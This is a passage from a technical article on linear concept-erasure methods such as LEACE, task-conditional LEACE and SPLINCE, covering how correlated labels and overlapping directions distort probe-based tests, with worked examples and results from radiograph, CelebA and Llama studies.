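s₁m₁ + (1 − s₁)m₀ and s₀m₁ + (1 − s₀)m₀,

which differ by (s₁ − s₀)(m₁ − m₀). Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. The labels are associated, so s₁ and s₀ differ, and therefore m₁ must equal m₀. But then correct and incorrect answers have the same mean, and no linear probe can read correctness.

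The argument doesn't depend on how the eraser works, so it applies to every representation, including one from a nonlinear method. SPLINCE keeps the covariance with B by design, so it must leave approval linearly readable within at least one value of B.

An eraser that achieves guardedness overall and keeps some signal for B must leave conditional leakage, which is information about A that a probe can detect among examples with the same value of B. In the example, the surviving sum is B − 0.8A + noise. Nine in ten approved answers are correct, compared with one in ten disapproved answers, so the B term raises the approved group's average score by 1.6 relative to the disapproved group's. The −0.8A term cancels this difference by making each approved answer's score 1.6 lower than that of a disapproved answer of the same correctness. Among correct answers alone, the sum therefore separates approved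 from disapproved answers with an AUROC of 0.96, with approved answers scoring lower. A new probe for approval detects no signal on the full dataset, but the retrained probe for correctness still gives answers lower scores if they are approved.

The same paper proves a version of this result for complete erasure. If the representation is statistically independent of A and still carries information about B, then A and the representation must be dependent conditional on at least one value of B. Nonlinear erasers cause similar damage. The 2026 paper *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes a simulation that gradually strengthened the dependence between the erased concept and one coordinate of the data. Prediction of the erased concept stayed at chance throughout. Two independent coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one became steadily harder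 to recover as the dependence grew.

Independent labels remove the conflict, but conditional leakage can still occur. If approval has one direction among correct answers and a different one among incorrect answers, LEACE deletes a single direction and leaves some of the approval signal in at least one group.

### Erasing within each value of the second concept

The two standards conflict, so a researcher has to choose one. Task-conditional LEACE, introduced by He and colleagues, drops the requirement that approval be unreadable overall and removes only the approval signal within each value of B. Fitting it takes four steps.

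1. Split the answers into correct and incorrect ones, and compute the covariance between representation and approval separately in each group. Call the results c₁ and c₀.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ over all the answers together.
3. Whiten c₁ and c₀, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the directions they span, of which there are at most two.
4. Apply the usual LEACE formula with this new Q.

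The method applies ordinary LEACE to two labels in place of the approval label. The first is approval minus its average among correct answers, set to zero for incorrect answers. The second is approval minus its average among incorrect answers, set to zero for correct answers. LEACE's guarantee of the smallest mean squared change therefore holds for erasing these two labels. Fitting the eraser requires approval and correctness labels for every answer, but the fitted eraser is a single map that also works on unlabelled answers.

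The method deliberately leaves approval readable through correctness. On the fitting data, with both labels coded 0 or 1, the erased representation x′ satisfies

Cov(x′, A) = (approval rate among correct answers − approval rate among incorrect answers) × Cov(x′, B).

This is the covariance that would remain if the representation contained nothing about approval beyond correctness. In the worked example, the eraser turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0.64x₁). A linear probe for approval still reaches an R² of 0.51, entirely because correct answers tend to be approved. A researcher therefore cannot confirm that this eraser worked by training a new approval probe on the whole dataset, and has to run the probe within each value of B. The eraser is also not guaranteed to remove nonlinear traces of approval within those groups.

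Task-conditional LEACE makes the two hypotheses easier to tell apart in the erase-and-test experiment than ordinary LEACE does. Suppose a network stores only approval, twice, as x₁ = A + noise and x₂ = A + noise. Before erasure, a probe for correctness reaches an R² of 0.57 by using approval. Both erasers reduce this to zero, because only the difference between the two noise terms remains. In the network with separate axes, the R² after erasure is 0.17 with ordinary LEACE and 0.80 with task-conditional LEACE.

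### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports a test on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The target concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The second concept was the presence of a pneumothorax. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 (88%) showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. This gap of 0.77 is close to the 0.8 in the invented table.

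RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They fitted the erasers and the pneumothorax probes on one part of the remaining patients and the tube probes on another part. The tube probes for the conditional test also received the diagnosis as input. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

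| What the probe distinguishes | Before erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Untreated pneumothorax from images with neither, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax from images with neither, linear probe | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of a linear probe and a neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
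| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax probe's performance by 0.176, and the conditional version lowered it by 0.042, about a quarter as much. Comparisons between images that differed in tube status accounted for 73% of the drop under LEACE. As in the worked example, the treated cases were the easiest to detect before erasure, because the tube served as a clue. After LEACE they were much harder to detect than untreated ones, because the score now offset the higher rate of pneumothorax among images with tubes.

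Keeping the tube as a clue doesn't explain all of the conditional version's advantage, because that version also beat LEACE on images without a tube, 0.854 to 0.808. The small neural network lost only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about pneumothorax was still in the representation, but in a form that linear probes could not use.

The study also shows that a check over the whole dataset can miss conditional leakage. After LEACE, the tube could still be predicted among images with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). Over the whole dataset, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new patients, the better of the two probes scored 0.804 without knowing the diagnosis, below the 0.886 from guessing by diagnosis alone. Without the same-diagnosis test, these two results would suggest that the representation contains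 no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

Part of this leakage could come from fitting the eraser on a limited sample, so the researchers also fitted it on the same images they tested. Within the two diagnosis groups, a linear probe still reached 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the conditional version. The linear leakage that the theory predicts is therefore present here, but small. Most of the 0.771 came from nonlinear reading, which neither eraser prevents.

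DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, two other image models, gave similar results. LEACE lowered the performance of their linear pneumothorax probes by 0.169 and 0.170, and the conditional version avoided about three-quarters of that loss. The conditional version made tube status within a diagnosis slightly more readable, by 0.025 and 0.023.

The researchers also tried subtracting the group means using each image's true tube label, as Oracle LEACE does. This increased conditional leakage. Among images with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for predicting the tube label rose from 0.877 before erasure to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

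### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The second study used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, to test how the damage varies with the association between labels, which one pair of medical labels cannot show. The researchers explored the data from 20% of the people and set aside the other 80% until they had fixed their hypotheses. They chose 100 ordered pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images in all four combinations. The difference in the second attribute's rate between images with and without the target ranged from 0 to 0.684, and was largest for smiling and high cheekbones. The representations came from the image models CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

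All four models still showed conditional leakage after LEACE. Among images with the same value of the second attribute, probes could read the erased attribute with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900. Most of this leakage was again nonlinear. With CLIP, a linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.579, and 0.619 in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association.

The damage to the second attribute was small on average, because most pairs were only weakly associated. The researchers measured the part of the linear probe's loss that came from comparing images with different values of the erased attribute. It was 0.011 to 0.014 across all pairs and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. They could also predict this loss from the unerased representations, because guardedness forces a known offset between the groups, and the offset determines the loss if scores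 are normally distributed with equal variance. The predictions were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. On the radiographs, the same formula predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128.

One hypothesis, that the conditional version would reduce this part of the loss across all pairs, failed. This part of the loss did fall, to between 0.0044 and 0.0069, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.039 for the four models. But the analysis plan included twelve tests, and after the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests, they were between 0.056 and 0.109. The statistical procedure was also flawed, because the rule for minimum group sizes left only 356 of 1,000 bootstrap resamples valid for this test.

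The failure is mostly due to the benefit being concentrated in the most strongly associated third, where the conditional version cut the loss by 0.020 to 0.022, about two-thirds of it. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the weakest third the loss was 0.0003 to 0.0009 larger, probably because the conditional version deletes up to two directions where LEACE deletes one. The breakdown by thirds was descriptive, so the confirmed evidence for the method's advantage comes from the radiographs. Approval and correctness would need to be about as closely associated as tubes and collapsed lungs for a similar gain.

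### False positives in earlier tests

These problems also affect erasers that learn directions from probes. Kumar and colleagues explain why a probe uses a correlated concept's features even when it could classify without them. In a maximum-margin classifier, only the few examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies. If the correlated feature separates those examples, putting a little weight on it widens the gap between the classes, so the classifier uses it.

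To measure the consequences, they built a test with a known right answer. They trained a text classifier only on examples with a single value of the target concept, so it had no opportunity to learn to use that concept. Erasing the concept should therefore leave this "clean" classifier unaffected. They then ran INLP on fitting data in which the two labels agreed on anywhere from 50% of examples (no correlation) to nearly all of them.

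One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "nobody" as the target concept. INLP reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except 50%, where the labels are uncorrelated. On two Twitter tasks, with the author's gender and race as targets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On a synthetic task, accuracy fell to chance even without correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. The loss of dimensions over many rounds explains the drop without correlation, and the faster drop at higher levels shows the effect of correlation.

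A researcher who read these drops as evidence of use would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation, gender or race. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic task, with labels that agreed 80% of the time, stopping when accuracy first dropped still made a classifier that had not relied on the concept depend on it. Its output probability moved by about 25 percentage points when the concept changed in the text.

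LEACE avoids INLP's long series of deletions but still makes this error. Holstege and colleagues repeated the clean-classifier test on the contradiction task, with two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence as the target. LEACE, R-LACE and INLP all reduced accuracy, and they reduced it more when the labels were more strongly correlated in the data used to fit the eraser.

### When a correct erasure looks incomplete

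Correlation can also make a correct erasure look like a failure. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two verbs. A model has one axis for grammatical number and another for the choice of verb, but it uses only "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). Deleting the number axis is the right edit, but the verb still reveals the number, because "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. The remaining representation therefore still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Only an eraser that also deleted the choice of verb would bring this measure to zero.

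They break the correlation in the measurement by splitting each representation into the part the eraser deletes and the part it keeps, then combining parts from different, independently chosen texts. The language model's predictions for these combinations show how much each part contributes to the concept. They call the measure counterfactual because no natural text would produce some of the combinations.

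Guerner and colleagues applied the counterfactual measure to LEACE in GPT-2 and Llama 2. For the grammatical number of English verbs in GPT-2, LEACE appeared to remove 69% of the information by the ordinary measure and 78% by the counterfactual one. For opinions in restaurant reviews, the ordinary measure was usually far lower than the counterfactual one, in one case 27% compared with 74%. LEACE had often found the concept's direction more accurately than the ordinary measure suggested. Even so, the counterfactual measure averaged 64% across all concepts and models. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether the remaining information reflected correlations in the data used to fit LEACE or a nonlinear encoding.

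### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to fit the eraser on data with equal numbers of all four combinations of labels. This works with any eraser and restores the R² of 0.80 in the worked example, but it shrinks the dataset. A balanced set would keep only 20 of the 100 invented answers. The radiographs include 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so a balanced set would have 680 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each representation. Giving more weight to the rare images keeps the whole dataset, but the estimate for the rare combination still depends on the same 170 images.

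The data has to be balanced across combinations of the labels. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), image probes trained on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept often achieved high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompanied the concept. Balancing approval against correctness likewise does not correct for a third property correlated with approval, such as length or a confident tone.

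Erasing within each value of B uses all the data without artificially balancing it, but the rarest combination of labels still limits its accuracy. For radiographs without a pneumothorax, the estimate relied on about 100 images with tubes, and in that group a linear tube probe scored higher after the conditional version (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). The method also needs a reliable correctness label for every answer in the fitting data. If people are more inclined to mark an answer correct when they like it, the groups will mix liking with correctness, which the experiment is meant to separate.

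Holstege and colleagues offer an alternative, joint subspace estimation, which fits directions for both concepts together and forces them to be perpendicular. It deletes a direction only if that direction predicts the target better than the second concept. On simulated data with separate axes, it preserved the second concept, while INLP, R-LACE and LEACE removed part of it. But it does not guarantee linear guardedness, and it becomes more sensitive to noise as the correlation grows. On the contradiction task, where BERT may have merged the two concepts during training, joint subspace estimation did about as well as LEACE and R-LACE when the researchers tested ordinary classifiers on uncorrelated data.

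Counterfactual pairs, which Kumar and colleagues recommend, avoid the correlation because a writer changes whether the user would approve of an answer while leaving its correctness and everything else the same. The average difference between the two versions then points along approval alone, and in the worked example it is (0, 2). Unlike balanced data, good pairs also hold constant the properties that nobody thought to label.

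Such pairs take a lot of work to write, and an edit that adds praise usually also adds length. Kumar and colleagues note that how well the concept is removed depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they capture every aspect of it. If every edit adds a compliment, the eraser will remove compliments but may leave other sources of approval, such as agreement with the user's stated opinion.

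## Damage caused by shared directions and by the choice of projection

Erasing approval can damage the network's representation of correctness even when the two labels are independent, because the network may store the two concepts along overlapping directions. The damage is often smaller than one would expect from the overlap. The measured damage depends on the probe and, for some probes, on the choice of projection.

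### Independent concepts on overlapping directions

Let A (approval) and B (correctness) be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A layer stores A along the unit vector u = (1, 0) and B along the unit vector v = (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between the directions is 0.8. Each number also contains independent noise with variance 0.25:

x₁ = A + 0.8B + noise and x₂ = 0.6B + noise.

Because the labels are independent, the covariance between x and approval is σ_A = u, and the covariance between x and correctness is σ_B = v. A linear eraser has to send u to zero, which leaves only multiples of x₂. The R² of a retrained linear probe for correctness falls from 0.66 to 0.59, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 88% if the noise is normally distributed.

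The loss is small because x₁ was a poor source of information about correctness. It contains more of B than x₂ does, but it also contains A, which adds noise with variance 1 when a probe reads B. A probe on x₁ alone reaches an R² of 0.34, and one on x₂ alone reaches 0.59. The sin²θ rule gives the same answer, since the angle between the two covariance vectors after whitening is 71°.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cosines.

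| Cosine between the directions | R² for B before | R² for B after erasing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0 |

The damage depends on the noise as well as the cosine. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a cosine of 0.8, R² is 0.97 both before and after erasure. With no noise, a probe could read B perfectly from x₂ at any cosine below 1.

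Correlated labels do far more damage than overlapping directions of the same nominal strength. With perpendicular directions, a label correlation of 0.8 reduced R² from 0.83 to 0.17. When the directions also had a cosine of 0.8, R² fell from 0.85 to 0.05. Fitting the eraser on balanced data raised the last figure to 0.59, the value for overlapping directions alone. Comparing the two fits therefore shows how much of the damage comes from the correlation between labels.

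### What a cosine leaves out

Changing the units of a representation can change the cosine between two directions without changing how well a linear probe can predict the concepts. If the layer stored x₂ multiplied by ten, the cosine between the directions for A and B would fall from 0.8 to 0.13. Dividing the probe's weight on x₂ by ten would cancel the change, so both R² values would stay the same. Whitening the original example gives a cosine of 0.33.

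Correlated labels can also produce a high cosine. In the earlier network with perpendicular axes and a label correlation of 0.8, the mean difference for approval points along (0.8, 1) and the mean difference for correctness points along (1, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.98, although the network stores each concept in a separate number. A researcher who found such a cosine in a real model could not tell from it alone whether it came from the network or the dataset.

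In Klein's restaurant reviews, service and food overlapped with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. If two independent concepts in the invented layer overlapped that much, a retrained probe would keep between 86% and 96% of its R². These percentages don't transfer to real layers, which have different noise and many more dimensions, but concepts with a cosine in this range can still be easy for a linear probe to separate.

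A linear map can separate two concepts unless the cosine between their directions is exactly 1 or −1. Even then, a nonlinear function may be able to distinguish them.

### Three projections with one kernel

For a target with two values, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the form

r(x) = x − σ_A · t·(x − μ), with t·σ_A = 1.

The weights t define a score that estimates approval, and the eraser subtracts that score times σ_A. The condition t·σ_A = 1 ensures that this removes all covariance with approval. All three projections therefore have the same kernel, the line through σ_A. They differ only in t, which determines the range.

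Mean projection takes t along σ_A, and LEACE takes it along Σ⁻¹σ_A. SPLINCE minimises the mean squared change, as LEACE does, but adds a second constraint to the one for linear guardedness:

Pσ_A = 0 and Pσ_B = σ_B.

The second constraint keeps the covariance with correctness unchanged, which also preserves the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) combines the two methods, using covariance constraints to limit the choice of erasers and a minimum-distortion criterion to select one.

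For two labels, the solution follows from the covariances. SPLINCE takes the best linear estimate of approval and subtracts just enough of the best linear estimate of correctness to make the result uncorrelated with correctness. In symbols, t is proportional to

Σ⁻¹σ_A − c Σ⁻¹σ_B, where c = σ_AᵀΣ⁻¹σ_B / σ_BᵀΣ⁻¹σ_B.

Since this score does not covary with correctness, subtracting it does not change the covariance between the representation and correctness. For concepts with several values, the same idea determines the projection's kernel and range in whitened coordinates. The kernel contains every direction that covaries with the target, and the range contains every direction that covaries with the second concept, plus everything perpendicular to both sets of directions.

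The example with a cosine of 0.8 shows what each score picks up.

| Projection | Score subtracted from x₁ | What the score contains | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | x₁ | A + 0.8B + noise (variance 0.25) | (0, x₂) | 1.89 |
| LEACE | x₁ − 0.79x₂ | A + 0.33B + noise (variance 0.40) | (0.79x₂, x₂) | 1.51 |
| SPLINCE | x₁ − 1.33x₂ | A + noise (variance 0.69) | (1.33x₂, x₂) | 1.69 |

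Mean projection removes all of the correctness signal in x₁ and LEACE removes part of it. SPLINCE removes none, but its estimate of approval is noisier, and that noise enters the edited representation.

SPLINCE has no solution when σ_A and σ_B are parallel, because P would have to both send the same direction to zero and leave it unchanged. They are parallel when the layer stores only one of the concepts, so that the other is readable only through the correlation between the labels, or when it stores two independent concepts along the same line.

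### Why retrained probes cannot tell them apart

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved that projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions from linear probes retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

Let P and P′ be two projections with the same kernel, leaving aside the constant shift. P leaves its own output unchanged, so it sends x − Px to zero. This difference is therefore in the shared kernel, and P′ also sends it to zero. Hence P′x = P′Px, and by the same reasoning Px = PP′x. Each edited representation is a linear function of the other, so any linear probe on one has a counterpart on the other that makes the same predictions. The best probes on the two representations therefore make the same predictions too.

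In the example, all three projections leave multiples of x₂, which a retrained probe can rescale freely. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE therefore give the same result when a researcher uses retrained probes to test whether correctness survives the erasure of approval. The result still depends on the kernel, the set of directions a projection deletes. INLP usually deletes more directions than LEACE, and task-conditional LEACE deletes different ones, so the theorem does not imply that either gives the same result as LEACE.

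The choice of range matters for a regularised probe, because using a smaller signal requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. It also matters for a frozen probe, which the researcher fitted before the erasure and cannot adjust afterwards. The table gives the R² for correctness in the same example. The regularised probe minimises its mean squared error plus 0.5 times the squared length of its weights.

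| Projection | Retrained probe | Retrained probe with penalty | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| LEACE | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| SPLINCE | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

All three rows contain the same information, but SPLINCE does best under the penalty because it spreads a larger copy of the surviving signal across both numbers, so a probe can reach the same score with smaller weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters found that the gap between the projections vanished as the regularisation was weakened, which agrees with the theorem.

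LEACE does best with the frozen probe, and if that probe was fitted by least squares, no eraser that achieves linear guardedness can give it a smaller squared error on the fitting data. This is because LEACE replaces every weighted sum of the original numbers with the closest one, in mean square, that is uncorrelated with approval. Applied to the frozen probe's score, this gives the same prediction that a retrained probe would reach. If a frozen and a retrained probe disagree after LEACE, the cause must therefore be something other than the erasure, such as a different loss, a penalty or new data.

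Results for frozen probes can differ much more when the labels correlate. In the network with perpendicular axes and a correlation of 0.8, a frozen probe reaches an R² of 0.17 after LEACE and 0.15 after mean projection. After SPLINCE, its R² is −2.5, far worse than always guessing the average. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the probe's score and correctness but increases the score's variance fivefold. A threshold at zero still labels 66% of the answers correctly under all three methods, because in two dimensions the scores differ only in scale. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the projections can also change how a frozen probe ranks the answers.

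Erasure results need to include the type of probe used. A retrained probe measures the linear information that remains, while a frozen probe measures whether a probe trained before the erasure can still use that information. A frozen probe may fail only because the erasure has shifted or stretched its input. The model's later layers are also frozen, and they are nonlinear, so two projections that give the same result with a retrained probe can change the model's behaviour in different ways.

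### SPLINCE in language models

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested the choice of projection in three frozen Meta models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Their prompts contained profession words that indicate gender either by definition, as "waitress" does, or by stereotype, as "nurse" does. The researchers erased stereotypical gender, chose factual gender as the concept to keep, and estimated how strongly each model relied on each concept. A successful method should reduce reliance on the stereotype while preserving reliance on factual gender.

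Llama 3 8B relied less on factual gender even with SPLINCE. SPLINCE's second constraint preserves the covariance between the representation and a label, averaged over the fitting data, but not how much that label affects the model's next-word prediction. Likewise, if a researcher erased an assistant's approval signal while preserving the covariance with correctness, the assistant could still rely less on correctness.

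*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* also uses Winobias, a set of sentences that each contain two professions and a pronoun. The model has to work out which profession the pronoun refers to, and the right answer sometimes follows a gender stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. The paper reports that SPLINCE outperformed the baseline erasers on this task and on the web biographies that earlier studies used, with the least damage to the main task.

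The method works less well in a model's middle layers because the edited representation then passes through further nonlinear layers, which may depend on much more than its covariance with a single label. Keeping that covariance unchanged at layer 15 therefore does not guarantee that the same information reaches the output.

### The cost of keeping one of two nearly parallel directions

A linear map that deletes one direction and keeps an overlapping one has to stretch something else. *Hidden not Deleted* gives a lower bound on how much. Let u and v be unit vectors with cosine ρ, and suppose that P sends u to zero and leaves v unchanged. Then P must lengthen some input by a factor of at least

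1/√(1 − ρ²).

This follows from writing v as ρu + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to u. P maps u to zero and leaves v unchanged, so it must map √(1 − ρ²)s to v. Since v has length 1, P stretches s by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is the factor in the bound.

At a cosine of 0.8 the factor is 1.67, which SPLINCE reaches in the example when it turns (0, 1) into (1.33, 1). The factor rises to 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999. Anything else the layer stores along s, including noise and unrelated concepts, grows by the same factor.

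Limiting the amplification requires giving up part of one goal. If P must delete u completely without lengthening any input, then at a cosine of 0.99 it moves v by at least 86% of v's length. LEACE does not have to satisfy the bound, because its constraint applies only to the erased concept. In the example, it stretches inputs by a factor of at most 1.27 but shrinks part of the correctness signal.

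A retrained probe can undo the stretching, but the rest of a frozen model cannot. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a wide range of intervention methods often push representations outside the distribution the model normally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless, for example when they lie in a direction that later layers don't use. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the model's behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the erased concept. This risk is worth checking when the amplification is strong. If the model gives fewer correct answers after SPLINCE erases approval, it may have relied on approval, or the edit may have pushed its activations outside their usual range.

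### Opposite features in a small autoencoder

*Hidden not Deleted* tests the extreme case, a cosine of −1, in small networks where the correct answer is known. Each network is an autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, with negative outputs set to zero. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The researchers placed two features in exactly opposite directions on one axis, then tried to suppress one and measured the damage to the other.

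The two features lie on opposite sides of one axis, so a linear projection that removes the axis removes both. The network can still use both, because one output responds to the positive side of the axis and the other to the negative side. The features occur together in only about 1% of inputs, so the sign usually shows which one is present.

The table gives averages over 30 networks. The middle column measures how well the network's output still detects the suppressed feature.

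| Intervention | Suppressed feature, AUROC | Opposite feature, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove the encoder direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Multiply the suppressed feature's readout by 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train the outputs to suppress the feature, with the encoder fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Removing the encoder direction deletes the line along which the feature enters the compressed layer. LEACE did almost the same damage to the opposite feature as this removal did. An output that was always zero would have an error of about 0.041, so both edits left the network with no useful reconstruction of the opposite feature. Removing the encoder direction raised the average error over the 15 features other than the suppressed one from 0.0228 to 0.0276, and LEACE raised it to 0.0270. The features were independent in the data, so label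 correlation cannot explain the damage.

The readout interventions changed only how the network converts its four internal numbers into the suppressed feature's output. They did not affect the opposite feature, but they did not erase the suppressed one. Multiplying the readout by 1/17 made the output smaller without changing its ranking of the inputs. Training reduced the ranking to chance by pushing the output below the cut-off at zero. When the researchers then restored only that output's bias, the AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.820, so the compressed layer still contained the feature.

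In these networks, the erase-and-test experiment would erase the second feature along with the first. The usual conclusion would be that the network does not separate the two features, even though its outputs distinguished them before the edit. A readout intervention would avoid this damage, but it would not answer the question about approval and correctness, because it blocks only one readout of a concept and every other computation can still use that concept.

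Networks do not always store two features in opposite directions. The researchers also trained 1,200 networks without imposing any directions. When the two features were independent, 13 of 240 networks stored them in nearly opposite directions (cosine below −0.9). When the features never occurred together, 116 of 240 networks did, although keeping the features apart also made each one rarer. Approval and correctness usually occur together, so these results do not suggest that a chat assistant would store them in opposite directions.

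### Why survival under SPLINCE is weak evidence

SPLINCE avoids some of the damage that LEACE does, but its second constraint guarantees part of the result when a researcher uses it to test whether a network keeps approval and correctness separate. The constraint leaves the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers exactly as it was before the edit. If the researcher counts that difference as the survival of correctness, the test cannot fail on the fitting data, even if the network does not keep the two concepts separate.

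If the network stores only approval, the two covariance vectors are parallel and SPLINCE has no solution. Finding no solution could therefore be informative in principle, but in practice sampling error almost always makes the estimated vectors differ slightly, so the formula still returns an eraser.

In the network that stores approval twice, as x₁ = A + noise and x₂ = A + noise, with a label correlation of 0.8, the true covariance vectors are (1, 1) for approval and (0.8, 0.8) for correctness. If the estimates are (1, 1) and (0.81, 0.79), SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (40.5d, 39.5d), where d = x₁ − x₂. Approval cancels out of d, leaving only the difference between the two noise terms, enlarged about 40 times. The standard deviation of the first coordinate rises from 1.1 to about 29. On the fitting data, the edited representation still has a covariance of (0.81, 0.79) with correctness, as the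 constraint requires. But it contains no information about correctness, so a retrained probe will do no better than chance on new answers.

A fresh probe on new data reveals this failure, since SPLINCE does not guarantee that probe's accuracy. However, by the equal-kernel theorem, an unregularised linear probe would make the same predictions after LEACE, so SPLINCE adds no evidence when the test uses such a probe. A regularised probe may score higher after SPLINCE, but only because SPLINCE enlarged a signal that the researcher had chosen to preserve.

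The incompatibility proof in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* implies that SPLINCE also leaves conditional leakage when the labels are associated. A probe that still predicts correctness after erasure may therefore also be using information about approval.

SPLINCE is still useful for intervening in a frozen model, where a researcher may want to weaken the approval signal while disturbing the correctness signal as little as possible. It can also help explain why LEACE hurts performance. If accuracy drops sharply after LEACE but not after SPLINCE, LEACE probably caused the drop by removing correctness signal, so the drop is poor evidence that the model relied on approval.

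## Controls for the probe test and how to read its outcomes

Suppose that erasing approval lowers a correctness probe's accuracy from 90% to 75%. The two concepts may share a signal in the layer, or almost any edit might have lowered the probe's accuracy. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher repeats the measurement with other erasures and on other data.

### Random directions and the size of the edit

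The simplest control is to delete the same number of directions chosen at random, as Elazar and colleagues did in amnesic probing. If this harms correctness as much as erasing approval does, the harm probably comes from the loss of dimensions. In a layer with d dimensions, deleting a direction drawn at random in whitened coordinates removes 1/d of the R² for correctness on average. With 768 dimensions, deleting one random direction removes about 0.13% of the R², and deleting 300 removes about 39%. The control therefore matters most for INLP, which can delete many directions. In *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an online write-up of tests on an image model, removing more than one direction with INLP badly damaged all three visual concepts, although they were independent in the data. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that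 random projections harmed the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases.

A single random draw is not enough, because draws vary. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

Random directions also tend to make a smaller edit than the learned direction. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the direction learned from annotations carried 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its control. A random subspace of k directions in a 5,120-dimensional layer captures only about k/5,120 of the squared length, so the control could not separate an effect specific to the tested direction from one that any heavily used direction would produce.

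One remedy is to rescale the random edit so that it removes the same amount as the real one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) does this when comparing the removal of a vision-language direction from a model's early layers with the removal of 20 random directions. Removing the real direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, while removing the random ones had an average effect of −1.9 points, with a spread of 3.6. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a size-matched control for LEACE in BERT. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank the distances between minimally different inputs by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for random erasure.

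Rescaling the random-direction control does not help when the test retrains a linear probe. Subtracting the component along a direction deletes it, but subtracting three times the component only multiplies it by −2, which a new probe can undo by changing one weight. The researcher instead has to match the size by deleting more random directions, or random directions that carry more variance.

Rescaled edits are more useful with frozen probes and running models, but they can be too disruptive there. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) warns that a random direction may disrupt the model just by pushing activations outside their normal region. It therefore adds a control that applies 20 other directions drawn from the same learned dictionary of features, each at the same strength.

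### An unrelated concept and a positive control

Unlike the approval direction, a size-matched random direction is not fitted to labels. A researcher can therefore also erase a third concept unrelated to correctness, such as whether an answer contains a list. If this harms correctness as much as erasing approval does, the harm is not specific to approval. A version that takes less work is to fit the eraser to shuffled approval labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used both random and shuffled-label directions when they shifted a model's activations, matching the layer, position and size of the edit.

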